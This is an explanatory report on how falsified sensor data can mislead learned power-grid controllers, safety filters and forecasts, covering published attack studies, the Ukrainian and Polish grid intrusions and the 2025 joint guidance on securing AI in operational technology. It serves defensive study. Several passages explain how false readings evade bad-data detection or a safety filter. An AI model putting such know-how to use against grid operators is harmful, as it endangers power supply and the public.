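After a serious fault, voltages may not recover unless the operator sheds some load within seconds. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* (Wan, Zeng and Sun, 2022) describes attacks on controllers that make this decision on the IEEE 39-bus system. The controllers read the voltages at four buses and the remaining load at three of them.

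With genuine readings, the voltage was below the required recovery curve 0.7% of the time. Attacks that only tried to disturb the controller's decisions raised this to 0.9%. Attacks designed to stop the controller from shedding load raised it to between 27% and 39%, although they changed the readings by the same amount on average. The attacks also worked, though less strongly, against two other controllers whose internals the attacker did not know.

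In this case the harmful action was to do nothing, which is also the correct action on a normal day. An experiment that only measures how much an attack changes the controller's output could therefore miss the most dangerous attacks.

### Switching lines on a transmission grid

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2021) studied how small changes in the data could alter the decisions of controllers that switch lines, in *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization*. Many later experiments limit the size of the change but do not check whether the false readings obey the network equations. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2023) addressed this gap in *Physics-Constrained Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based SCOPF*. SCOPF is security-constrained optimal power flow, a form of dispatch that allows for equipment failures. Their false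 readings satisfied the nonlinear physical constraints and evaded bad-data detection, and they report severe effects on winning models from the 2019 and 2020 L2RPN competitions.

Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, also attacked an L2RPN controller. They found that the Q values of its best actions were very similar, which made it fairly easy to change the action it chose. The attack cut average survival from 17.9 steps to 4.9, while random noise of the same size cut it to 14.4. But a controller that normally lasts only 18 steps, or an hour and a half, is poor, so this result is weak evidence about good controllers.

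Tjhay and colleagues tested a stronger controller on the IEEE 14-bus system, in 35 runs of up to four weeks. They have in mind an AI assistant that recommends actions to a human operator when lines are close to overloading. They simulated random missing values and faulty measurements, and separately an attacker who could change every reading by up to 10% at every step. In most settings, the controller survived for more than 90% of its normal time under both.

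A third attacker was itself trained by reinforcement learning to choose when and how to attack. Under its attack, the controller survived for less than 30% of its normal time, although only about 53 actions per thousand steps were changed. A few badly timed wrong actions can evidently do more harm than constant interference. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because this attacker could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, which a simple plausibility check might catch.

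The 10% limit is also questionable. Tjhay and colleagues took it from Zheng and colleagues, who held that state estimation cannot detect changes up to this size. But detection depends more on how consistent the false readings are with each other than on their size.

In the intended use, an operator would see each recommendation with its predicted effect and could reject it. The simulation carried out the controller's choices directly, so it can't show how many of the harmful ones an operator would have stopped.

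### Cutting lines

Pan and colleagues attacked the simulated grid itself and left the controllers' observations of it accurate. Their attacker could disconnect a line every 50 steps, choosing from about a sixth of the lines. Without attacks, the controller that won one 2020 competition kept the grid running for 738 of the 864 steps in a three-day simulation. It lasted 55 steps when the attacker chose lines at random and 35 when a trained attacker chose them. The winner of another competition lasted 7 steps under attack instead of the full 864.

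Under the N-1 rule, a real grid should survive the loss of any single line. Either the simulated grids had too little spare capacity to do so, or the controllers did not preserve that capacity. This weakness exists without false data, but it makes false data more dangerous. If losing one line is enough to cause a blackout, an attacker only has to make the controller open that line.

Attacks that Pan and colleagues trained on one controller also worked on others, so keeping a controller's design secret offers limited protection. The best controller in normal conditions was not the most robust. Under one of these attacks, the competition winner fell from 790 steps to 18, while the third-place controller fell from 451 to 98.

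### Is learning to blame?

False readings can mislead any controller, including one that follows a fixed rule, as in the voltage example. An experiment can show that learning makes the problem worse only if it subjects a conventional controller to the same attack. Of the attacks on controllers described here, only those by Chen, Arnold and colleagues were also tested on a conventional controller.

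The researchers compared two learned controllers with a model predictive controller, which uses a simplified model of the network to calculate the best actions for the period ahead and recalculates them at every step. The controllers managed generators and batteries to avoid overloads and voltage problems. The attacker could change the normalised readings by up to 5% and could query the controllers, but did not know how they worked. The table shows average rewards on the IEEE 39-bus system, where values closer to zero are again better.

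| Controller | No attack | Random noise | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| Learned (A2C) | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |
| Learned (PPO) | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |

A2C and PPO are two standard training algorithms. The first two rows are the best comparison because those controllers performed equally well without an attack. The chosen changes increased the conventional controller's penalties by about 70% and made the learned controller's penalties nearly six times as large. The contrast was greater on a 6-bus network, where the conventional controller's penalties rose by 9% and the learned controllers' penalties grew by factors of about 10 and 45. In one case, a learned controller charged a battery during peak demand and overloaded a line for more than eight hours of the day.

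This is decent evidence that learning adds a weakness, but it comes from two small networks and two learned controllers, neither of which had adversarial training. The PPO controller did better with random noise than without it, which suggests that its training had not gone well. The attack may also suit neural networks better than optimisation software, since it estimates how the output responds to small changes in the input. Model predictive control is also only one conventional method. Chung and Zhang call conventional voltage control vulnerable to strategic attacks, but they did not run a conventional controller on their network, so their results don't show whether it would have done better than the learned ones.

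A related study, *FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026), tested five fairly small language models on restoring power to local networks after a fault, using reports that could be incomplete or wrong but were not deliberately falsified. With noisy reports, the best language model scored 0.089 on a scale where 0 matches the best plan found and 1 is no better than doing nothing. An idealised version of conventional restoration software scored 0.054, and a simple method that takes the best-looking step each time scored 0.060. Larger models might do better, but these results give no reason to expect language models to cope with bad data better than existing software does.

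### What retraining and input repair cost

Adversarial training also helped in L2RPN. Pan and colleagues retrained the competition's winning controller while a trained attacker cut lines. Without an attack, the retrained controller now lasted the full three days. Under such attacks, it survived for 333 steps (about 28 hours), up from 46 (about 4 hours), but the attacker still caused a blackout well before the three days were over.

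In both this experiment and Chung and Zhang's, adversarial training improved performance under normal conditions, whereas it made the wind forecasts less accurate under normal conditions. Neither of the original controllers had fully learned its task, so adversarial training may have taught them things they should have learned anyway. A well-trained controller might lose some normal performance in becoming more robust.

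Wan, Zeng and Sun left the controller unchanged and added software that replaces the latest reading with the recent one that differs from it most. Voltages change little between readings, so the replacement has little effect in normal conditions, but it often removes false data concentrated in the latest readings. Under the most damaging attack, the defense cut the time below the required recovery curve from 39% to 16%. Without an attack, it reduced the reward by about 5% and did not change voltage recovery. The method relies on the earlier readings being mostly genuine. Wan, Zeng and Sun argue that an attacker who knew about it would gain little by spreading the changes over older readings, but they did not test this.

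### Limits on actions

An operator can also cap how much a controller may do at once. In the earlier voltage example, the false reading pushed the voltage over the limit in three hours. If the controller could move the voltage by only 0.00625 an hour, one transformer step in Chung and Zhang's simulation, this would take nine hours. Staff would have more time to notice a customer complaint or a reading from another source. But the controller would correct genuine voltage problems just as slowly, and a cap like this makes no sense for emergency load shedding, which has to be large and fast.

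### Safety filters that read the same data

A safety filter checks each proposed action against a model of the grid and blocks those that would break a limit. *FLARE* includes a filter that rejected 15,706 actions, of which 96.4% would have caused a physical violation, and no unsafe action took effect. The drawbacks were small, with 564 harmless actions blocked and some time lost on each rejected attempt. However, the filter had access to the true state of the simulated grid, while the language models had only the reports. No real control room has that access, so these results are the best that a filter could achieve.

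The dispatch example on the three-bus triangle shows how false data can get an unsafe action past the filter when the filter and the controller share their data. In the example, an expensive generator at bus 3 runs at 7.5 MW to keep line 1–3 within its limit of 145 MW. Suppose a learned controller issues a command to switch this generator off. With the true loads, the filter calculates a flow of 150 MW and blocks the command. If an intruder has made 15 MW of load appear to move from bus 3 to bus 2, the filter calculates 145 MW and allows the command, and the line overloads.

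A trusted meter on line 1–3 would prevent this. The filter could start from the measured flow of 145 MW, add the 5 MW that the action would shift onto the line, and block the action.

Researchers in robotics have designed filters for cases where nobody knows which sensors to trust. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, combine a filter with a method of estimating the state from redundant sensors, some of them compromised. They prove that the system stays safe under stated conditions. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) extends the idea to noisy sensors by allowing only actions that are safe in every plausible state. The tests were on a simulated vehicle and a drone, and applying the filters to a large grid would be much harder.

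In the triangle, such a filter would have to keep 5 MW of line 1–3 free to allow for a hidden 15 MW shift in load. The expensive generator would then run at 15 MW instead of 7.5 MW every day, whether or not anyone attacked.

Even a filter that reads falsified data has some value. A learned controller can overreact greatly to a 5% change in the readings, while the filter's physics-based calculation will usually be off by much less. The filter should therefore still block an action that would overload a line by 30%. An attacker would have to falsify the data well enough to mislead the physical model too, which is roughly what it takes to mislead conventional software.

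A filter can only block actions, though, so it would not have stopped the attacks on emergency control, which made the controller do nothing. In *FLARE*, too, the worst 5% of each model's runs had costs close or equal to that of taking no action, although the filter kept them all safe.

### Conventional backup

*Assured autonomy* (2025) argues that monitoring and fallback are part of power grid design, and that AI components should follow the same practice. Official guidance also covers human approval and fallback, but none of these experiments measured how well a conventional backup would limit the damage from an attack on a learned controller. Chung and Zhang cite an earlier voltage-control scheme that switches to local settings when it is compromised, and another that needs no external communication. Under local control, devices can't coordinate as well, so the network may lose more power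 or accept less solar output.

Deciding when to switch to the backup is harder. If the false readings look normal, the software that monitors the controller may not switch. A backup that is always active avoids this problem. For instance, a relay that measures the voltage at its own substation can shed load when the voltage stays too low, even if the controller has received false readings and done nothing.

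## Evidence from hardware test beds and working grids

Simulated attacks on trained models matter in practice only if grids use such models and attackers have a reason to deceive them. Surveys and operators' accounts show roughly where grids use machine learning. Reports on past attacks describe what intruders did once they had access, using methods much cruder than any in the simulations.

### Where grids use machine learning

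In November 2024, NERC published a white paper with a survey of how far the industry had taken particular uses of machine learning. The survey received 47 responses. Respondents rated each use from 0 ("will not use") to 5 ("in production").

| Use | Average rating | Largest share that could have had it in production |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting load | 2.83 | 57% |
| Predicting renewable output | 2.20 | 44% |
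| Improving state estimation | 1.48 | 30% |
| Generating switching orders | 1.08 | 22% |

The last column is an upper bound calculated from the averages. Switching orders averaged 1.08, so at most 22% of respondents could have given them a 5, and only if everyone else gave them a 0. The true share is probably well below that, since many organisations were presumably somewhere in between. The averages alone are also consistent with nobody having a given use in production.

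The sample was small, and organisations chose whether to take part. Those already interested in machine learning were probably more likely to answer, so the ratings may be too high for the whole industry. The ranking of the uses is more reliable than the ratings themselves, because this bias should raise all the ratings. Forecasting ranks first and also depends most on outside data. Switching orders, which tell staff or equipment which breakers to open and close, rank last.

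An earlier international survey was larger but less precise about what was running, because it asked about uses under consideration as well as uses in operation. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* describes the survey, which CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, conducted in late 2022 and early 2023. It had 109 participants in 26 countries, and 58 of them were system operators. A CIGRE working group then chose five uses for closer study, partly because they were mature: forecasting renewable output, predicting whether the grid would stay stable after a fault, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving congested lines. False data would matter most for predicting stability and relieving congestion, where it could make an unsafe grid look safe.

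### What operators say about their own projects

PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes projects that failed. PJM staff built a model to forecast the power exchanged with neighbouring grids, and it did very well on some of the connections. PJM planned to put it into production but dropped it because nobody had time to maintain it. Another model used outage tickets to work out when new equipment would be switched on. The text needed too much preparation, which differed from company to company, so PJM left the task to people.

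A third project addressed emergency load shedding. During a storm in 2022, PJM faced 16 transmission outages at once and ordered a utility to shed load. Its tools and procedures were designed for one problem at a time. Researchers developed a method that calculates how much load to shed and uses machine learning to suggest which local circuits to cut off. The method passed its tests, but PJM's staff concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan before PJM sent it out.

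PJM cited staffing, data preparation and usefulness, not security, as its reasons for abandoning projects. Even so, attackers cannot use false data to manipulate a model that never reaches the control room.

One of the abandoned projects also provides some real-world evidence about false alarms. PJM used anomaly detection on the loads at individual points of its network. When a storm crossed the region, the software detected anomalies along the storm's path. The changes were real, but staff could not tell from the alerts what to do, and PJM eventually discontinued the project. A detector of load-redistribution attacks would look for unusual patterns in much the same data, so during a storm its users would have to decide whether each alert came from the weather or an intruder.

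PJM had similar trouble with software that looked for unusual bids in one of its markets. An anomaly meant only that a bid differed from the rest, not that anyone had done something wrong. Changes in the market data also kept breaking the displays.

Walter and colleagues also describe how models lose accuracy as conditions change. In PJM's area, weekday peak demand fell by 10.4% on average between March and May 2020, during the pandemic, so models trained on earlier data no longer fitted. They say it can be hard to tell when a gradual decline is bad enough to justify retraining the model or switching to another system. Slow poisoning is hard to recognise because its effects can look like ordinary drift, and retraining might make them worse if the new data contain the false records. Walter and colleagues list data poisoning as a business risk, alongside accidental bias in the data, rather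 than under cybersecurity.

ERCOT displays its battery and large-load forecasts in an internal web tool that staff use to analyse market problems. It says adoption of machine learning has been slow, partly because the models are hard to interpret. It describes much of its own data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access. It also points out that a new model may make critical decisions depend on data that nobody had considered sensitive, so the security of those data may need to be reviewed. For example, a utility may have left its temperature archive unprotected because an error there would have affected only a report.

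Suppliers are more enthusiastic. The head of Amperon, which has used machine learning to forecast weather, demand and prices since 2018, told the trade publication Utility Dive that its short-term modelling now runs every hour and retrains continuously. This should help it keep up with changing demand, but false data could enter the model within hours, and the utility that buys the forecast may have no way to check the training data. Utility Dive also quotes an executive at Utilidata, which makes software for local networks, who says utilities often can't act on such models' recommendations because they lack the necessary communications and equipment. His admission is more credible than most suppliers' claims of success because he sells this technology.

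Forecasting therefore has the best evidence of regular use. Learned state estimation seems much less common, and none of these accounts describes a reinforcement-learning controller running a transmission grid. The simulated attacks on forecasts apply to systems that many grids already have, while those on reinforcement-learning controllers apply to equipment that grids may install.

### Tests on physical equipment

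The attacks on trained models described so far all ran in software. On a hardware test bed, engineers connect real relays, RTUs and control software to a computer that simulates the rest of the grid in real time. They can then falsify readings on an actual communications link and see how the equipment responds.

In a simple simulation of the line with the 100 MW limit, the attacker changes the reading from 95 to 70 MW, and the dispatch program immediately uses the false number. On a test bed, the number arrives only when the SCADA server next polls the RTU, and the server may flag such a sudden drop as suspect. The dispatch program then has to run, and the generator needs time to increase its output. Meanwhile, the relay at the substation measures the true current and can trip the line, whatever reading the control room receives. A test bed can show which of these happens first and whether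 an operator would notice.

In the best-known physical test of a cyberattack on grid equipment, the Aurora test of 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by sending harmful commands to the breaker that connected it to the grid. The test proved that commands alone can destroy a large machine, but it didn't involve false readings or a learned model. It is much weaker evidence about false readings, which cause harm only if software or staff respond to them badly and protective equipment doesn't intervene.

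Machine-learning software has also run on real grid equipment with no attacker involved. Utilidata has put its software and a chip made with NVIDIA into smart meters, where the software reads data from the local network 32,000 times a second. According to Utility Dive, a real-world demonstration with the University of Michigan found that utilities could use it to steady the voltage quickly when electric cars were charging. Utilidata helped run the study, so it is not independent evidence. A model inside the meter doesn't depend on readings sent from elsewhere, so an intruder on the link to the control centre can't deceive it by falsifying those readings. But utilities have to install the meters at customers' premises, where they are harder to protect physically.

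A test of an attack on a learned model would have to combine these elements. Engineers would give the same falsified readings to the trained model and to the conventional program it replaces, then measure how each one's response affects real equipment. Polling delays and local relays may stop attacks that succeed in simulation, but noise and missing readings from real equipment may also hide falsifications that a clean simulation would expose.

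### What intruders did in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers who had broken into the systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies opened breakers at more than 50 substations, according to the *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US programme on OT security. Dark Reading's *Lessons From The Ukraine Electric Grid Hack* reports that they used stolen credentials to operate the control systems remotely and that about 225,000 customers lost power. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, concluded that the attackers were also able to "blind system dispatchers" and that they wiped SCADA servers to delay recovery.

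In December 2016, attackers struck a Ukrainian transmission substation. E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) analyses the malware they reportedly used. (E-ISAC is the American power industry's centre for sharing information about threats, and is part of NERC.)

The 2022 attack required less malware written for specific equipment. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes the investigation by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, may have had access to the victim's SCADA system for up to three months. On 10 October it used the victim's own control software to send unauthorised commands to substations, and an unplanned power cut followed. The investigators could not recover the commands but believe they probably opened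 circuit breakers. The outage coincided with missile strikes on infrastructure across Ukraine. Two days later, the group erased data in the victim's office network.

Proska and colleagues see a trend towards simpler attacks. Across the 2015 and 2016 attacks, the intruders disabled backup power supplies, damaged communications equipment, attacked a protective relay and wiped control systems. In 2022 they seem to have only sent commands once inside the OT network. Mandiant estimates that the group may have developed this part of the attack in as little as two months. Using software already in place saved time and left fewer new files for defenders to notice.

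To deceive a state estimator, attackers would need to know how measurements across the network relate to each other, and to keep falsifying those measurements for as long as the deception lasts.

### The attacks on Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged equipment at the substations that connect 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms to the distribution grid. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer security incident response team, the device that controlled remote access at every affected farm was reachable from the internet and accepted logins without multi-factor authentication. Many of the devices behind it still had their default passwords.

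The intruders damaged RTUs and other devices, so the distribution operators could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity, but CERT Polska says the intruders' level of access put generation at risk too. Even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

On the same day, the intruders tried to destroy data at a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. Suspicious activity on its network had begun months earlier, and the intruders had stolen operational information. The plant's security software blocked the attack, and customers did not lose heat.

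In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* revealed that intruders had also attacked a smaller heat and power plant that supplied 50,000 residents. The intruders stopped industrial controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff restarted them quickly, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

The intruders had reached this plant through a wind farm. Both sites had devices on a private mobile network, which a distribution operator used to communicate with remote equipment. Any device on the network could contact any other, so access to one site gave the intruders a route to the other. CERT Polska found that this configuration was common in Poland and believes it is common elsewhere. It recommends isolating the devices from each other and treating such networks as untrusted.

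Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure overlapped heavily with that of a group known as Berserk Bear or Static Tundra, which had not been publicly linked to destructive attacks before. In *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, the industrial security company Dragos attributes the attack with moderate confidence to ELECTRUM, a group that overlaps with Sandworm. In *ELECTRUM*, Dragos also attributes the Ukrainian attacks of 2015 and 2016 to this group.

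SecurityWeek reported that Marcin Dudek, head of CERT Polska, knew of no other destructive cyberattack on the energy sector in a NATO or EU country. CISA responded with guidance on secure OT communications, according to ITPro's *CISA shares lessons learned from Polish power grid hack*.

The Polish attack is relevant to false data injection because someone who controls a site's RTU may be able to falsify its readings. The intruders had that kind of access at many sites at once, and they used it to break the devices. Dragos points out that wind and solar sites often share standard configurations, which lets an attacker repeat the same method across sites. That would also make widespread falsification easier, but nothing in CERT Polska's account suggests that the intruders tried it.

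### What the lack of a recorded case can prove

None of these reports describes an adversarial input aimed at a trained model, and no such attack on a working power grid appears to be publicly known. This is reasonably good evidence that no such attack has caused a major blackout, because investigators would look for the cause and would probably publish at least some of what they found. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has tried one.

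How much the lack of a recorded successful attack on a forecasting model proves depends mostly on how likely investigators are to recognise and publicly report one. If there had been five such attacks, each with a one in ten chance of being reported, the chance that none had come to light would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If each had a nine in ten chance of being reported, that figure would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

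The incident at the smaller Polish plant suggests that this likelihood may be low. Even after a turbine had stopped, the plant's staff first assumed that on-site contractors had made a mistake, and they reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated it as a possible attack because it knew about the other incidents that day, and then needed more than three months to work out what had happened. Some of the evidence was gone because the intruders had wrecked the device they used to enter the plant, and the staff had erased the controllers' logs when they restored the controllers from backups.

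In that case, investigators could work backwards from a stopped turbine. A falsified weather feed might leave only a 3% forecast error, which can also occur without an attack. ERCOT's slow discovery of some erroneous dispatch inputs also suggests that bad data can be hard to detect.

A utility could make such attacks easier to discover by keeping a protected copy of every input its models receive. After a large forecast error, staff could compare the temperatures the model used with the supplier's records. A mismatch would suggest that someone had changed the data in transit. The comparison would not expose false data that the supplier itself had received, but later measurements of the actual weather might.

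Another possible reason for the lack of cases is that few grids seem to let learned models control equipment, so attackers have had few such models to deceive. The past record therefore can't show how often attacks would occur if these models became common, and it gives no reason to assume that secret attacks are already happening.

### Why falsify a reading when you can open a breaker?

Many attackers who can rewrite a grid's measurements could probably also manipulate its equipment. If so, subtle false data injection adds little to the danger, and researchers are studying an attack that these attackers would have little reason to use.

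The recorded attacks support this objection. Intruders opened, or probably opened, breakers in Ukraine, and intruders in Poland destroyed devices and stopped controllers. These methods worked immediately and without a model of the network's equations. By contrast, the falsified loads in the three-bus dispatch example overloaded a line by only about 3%, and on a large grid the N-1 rule might prevent even that. An intruder who controls the substation at the end of the line could disconnect the line instead.

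A utility whose RTUs still have default passwords should change them before it spends money on a learned detector. New passwords would make it harder for an intruder to falsify readings or open a breaker, whereas a detector of false readings would address only the first.

But access to readings doesn't always bring control of equipment. An intruder may reach a historian, a one-way sensor link or a supplier's database without being able to send commands. The Polish wind farms are an example. CERT Polska explains that distribution operators in Poland typically require the farms to communicate with them through a simple serial link, which makes it harder for someone at a farm to attack the operator's network. The link exists to carry readings, so it would presumably carry false ones too. Someone who had taken over a farm could then affect the operator's picture of the grid without being able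 to reach its control-room systems.

False readings from the 30 wind farms might have led to wasteful dispatch, but they would have been unlikely to cause a blackout. An operator can be wrong about a farm's output by at most its full capacity, and the grid could have withstood the actual loss of all 30. False readings would be more serious if they affected a larger share of generation.

#### Concealment

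Opening a breaker reveals an attack at once. Staff can then close the breaker, disconnect the control system from the network and start an investigation. At the smaller Polish plant, recovery began while the intruders were still active. False readings could keep an attack hidden for longer by making the grid look normal while equipment is under strain.

Stuxnet is a precedent from outside the power industry. This malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and played recorded normal readings to the monitoring systems while the machines ran at harmful speeds. The false readings made the attack harder to notice but did not cause the damage themselves. In 2015, attackers also interfered with what Ukrainian dispatchers could see, but they did it by hiding information, which is simpler than inventing believable readings.

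Concealment is less useful to an attacker who wants a visible disruption. CERT Polska compares the Polish attacks to arson, and the 2022 outage in Ukraine coincided with missile strikes. The attackers in both cases would have gained little from hiding the damage afterwards. They stayed hidden for weeks or months beforehand, but they didn't need to falsify measurements to do so.

A long deception is also risky for the attacker, because each extra day gives staff another chance to check the screen against a trusted meter, a telephone report or a customer's complaint. The argument from concealment is strongest where damage builds up slowly and independent checks are rare, and weaker for a transmission line whose own relay measures the current.

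#### Financial gain

Small false readings could be more useful to a thief than a blackout, which would disrupt the market and attract investigators. In PJM's market, participants can buy financial transmission rights, which are tied to differences in electricity prices between places. These differences arise when a line is full and cheap power can't get through.

Suppose a trader owns rights to the price difference between two points on the grid for 100 MW, and false readings make a line look full when it isn't. If this raises the difference by $10 per megawatt-hour, the trader gains $1,000 an hour, or $500,000 over 500 hours, without any damage to equipment.

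Erroneous inputs have distorted prices in ERCOT, which makes part of this scenario believable. But someone who caused such errors on purpose would also need to hold the right financial contracts to profit from them, and the market operator would have a record of who did. Comparing unusual profits with unusual measurements might expose the scheme, although PJM's failed attempt to monitor bids shows that a strange trading pattern is weak evidence on its own.

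Criminals who want money also have simpler options. Dudek told the Associated Press that earlier attacks in Poland had involved ransomware, in which intruders lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Ransomware requires no knowledge of power markets. An insider or a skilled trader therefore seems more likely than most criminals to falsify data to manipulate the market.

#### Data from outside the control network

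The objection is weakest when the attacker has no access to the control network. Someone who has broken into a weather supplier can't open the utility's breakers, so false data may be the only way to affect the grid from there.

This possibility also fits what utilities use. Load forecasting had the highest rating in NERC's survey, and companies such as Amperon already sell machine-learning forecasts. An attack through a weather supplier might require fewer intrusions than falsifying meter readings consistently across dozens of substations.

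The attacker would have less control over the result, though, because operators can still correct the schedule during the day. An attacker who wanted a blackout would do better to look for a way into a substation.

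## What the joint guidance of December 2025 asks of operators

A utility that uses a learned model to help run the grid has to protect it from both ordinary break-ins and carefully falsified data. CISA and eight other agencies published advice for such organisations, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), on 3 December. The 25-page document is for owners and operators of all kinds of critical infrastructure, from wastewater plants to power grids.

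CISA wrote the guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre. The other agencies are the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation in the United States, and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies state that it does not override existing law.

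The advice covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents, which use such models to make decisions and act on them. The agencies chose these because they raise more complex safety and security questions than older methods, but say operators may also apply the advice to statistical models and rule-based automation. This extension makes sense for a grid, since false readings can also mislead a conventional state estimator.

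The named contributors are the oil company BP and five companies that sell security products (Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks). Some unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations also contributed, so it is unclear whether power companies had a say. The security companies know industrial networks well, but they also sell the kinds of monitoring that the agencies recommend. This is a reason to discount their praise of the guidance, though not the advice itself.

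### Deciding whether to use a model

The guidance's four principles are to understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in OT, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. They overlap a good deal. In practice, an operator would start by asking whether the job needs AI.

The agencies advise checking whether an established tool would meet the need before trying something newer and more complex. A utility that wants better voltage control, for example, would compare a learned controller with its existing rules and local settings. The comparison should cover cost, security, performance and safety, as well as the extra hardware and software that an attacker could target. It should also cover the utility's capacity to maintain the model. One of PJM's forecasting projects failed because PJM lacked that capacity.

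The agencies illustrate such an assessment with a hypothetical organisation that wants to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. Its targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. Data collection must use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth, and false alarms must be "rare".

The example is a poor template for a grid operator worried about false data. It lists only the risk that staff might replace equipment too early. Missing a failure could be much more expensive. An intruder who falsified the generator's sensor readings could cause either mistake.

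An operator that decides to use AI can buy a finished system, build one, or have a supplier adapt one. Building gives it the most control. Whichever it chooses, it and its suppliers should agree on who is responsible for security during design, procurement or development, deployment, and operation. Staff also need written procedures and enough training to judge the model's output and respond when it is wrong.

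### Protecting data and questioning suppliers

The agencies want operators to know where their training data is, keep it under their own control, and decide who may read or change it. They also ask operators to guard against deliberate and accidental poisoning, and against depending on synthetic data.

The joint guidance gives priority to two kinds of data. The first is engineering information, such as network diagrams and asset inventories, which stays useful to an attacker for years. On a grid, it could help an intruder work out the measurement matrix H and construct false readings that pass the residual test. The second is short-lived process data, such as voltages and temperatures. A model trained on these readings may retain traces of them long after the operator would have deleted them.

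The agencies also warn that gathering operational data in one place can help an attacker plan a more targeted attack. The simulated attack on the 300-bus system supports this warning, because the attacker's generative model needed only an archive of past readings.

Most of this advice is about keeping data secret, but to defend against false data injection, the operator needs to know whether a reading is genuine. The agencies recommend encryption, access controls and a data integrity programme, but they don't explain how to verify a reading. Sivesind (2025), in *NSA, CISA Guidance Demands a Secure-by-Design Approach for AI in OT*, tells readers they must sign data cryptographically and keep a dedicated risk register, neither of which the agencies mention. Signing would help because it lets the receiver detect changes made in transit, although it can't expose tampering inside the sensor.

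The agencies give even less attention to outside data, such as the weather feeds used in forecasting. They list a European technical report on the security of data supply chains but offer no advice of their own on checking a supplier's feed.

They have more to offer on equipment suppliers. Some OT devices now come with AI built in, and one of the agencies' examples is a model that predicts how grid frequency will change. A utility might install such a device without realising that it contains a model. The agencies therefore advise operators to negotiate contracts under which the supplier must:

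- describe the AI features in the product, list its software components and state where any model runs;
- warn customers on finding that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action;
- follow the operator's rules on whether it may train models on operational data;
- let the operator decide when to turn AI features on or off.

Operators should also ask whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection. The option to turn off the AI function may be the most useful protection against false data. A utility that suspects its voltage readings are false could turn that function off and keep using the rest of the device.

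The law firm Pillsbury thinks suppliers of AI-enabled OT products may face more pressure to disclose details of their models and report on safety. That would help smaller utilities, which have little bargaining power on their own. But the guidance doesn't require any supplier to agree to such disclosure or reporting.

### Sending data out without letting connections in

Suppose an outside company runs a model that predicts transformer failures from the data in a utility's historian. The simplest arrangement is to let the company's software log in to the historian whenever it needs data. This creates a permanent route into the control network, which anyone who breaks into the company can try to use. Intruders reached the smaller Polish heat and power plant through a similar standing connection.

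In a push-based architecture, the utility starts every transfer. A server inside the OT network sends selected readings to a storage area outside it, perhaps every five minutes, and the model reads them there. The model has no standing access to the OT network. The agencies prefer this arrangement or transfer through an intermediary, and they advise sending only the features or summaries the model needs. For data going to a business network, they recommend one-way transfer and a temporary storage area that staff audit.

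Push-based transfer protects the OT network from the model, but the model can still receive false readings. If an intruder has changed a line's recorded flow from 95 to 70 MW, the server will send out 70. Push-based transfer is also better suited to models that give advice than to models that control equipment. A voltage controller has to send commands to equipment, so one hosted outside the OT network would need a route back in. The agencies say that any new route should be approved and pass through the operator's existing buffer network between OT and IT.

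Forecasts have the same difficulty, because dispatch software needs them. A person could avoid an automatic connection by checking each forecast and entering it by hand, but this would be slow for a forecast that changes every hour.

### Testing in stages

The agencies recommend testing the model first on equipment built for testing. Early tests can be crude so that engineers can repeat them quickly. Later tests should use more realistic systems that are still separate from live operations, including hardware in the loop, where real devices exchange signals with a simulated process. The model should move to the live system only after enough of this testing, and should be tested further there.

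A first test of the voltage controller might use a simulated network and a virtual transformer. A later test would connect the controller to a real transformer control device and measure how long each command takes. Delays that are harmless in an office program can matter in voltage control, and the agencies specifically advise testing for them. Testing with the real device would also help fill the gap in evidence from physical equipment.

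The agencies also recommend red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They point operators to ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. They offer no ready-made OT test and acknowledge that current international standards for AI mostly concern IT.

### Records, limits and fallback

Once a model is running, the operator should keep an inventory of its AI components and everything that relies on them. If a learned model forecasts demand, the inventory should include the dispatch software that uses the forecast. The operator should also log each model's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and give the AI its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell its actions from those of a person or another machine.

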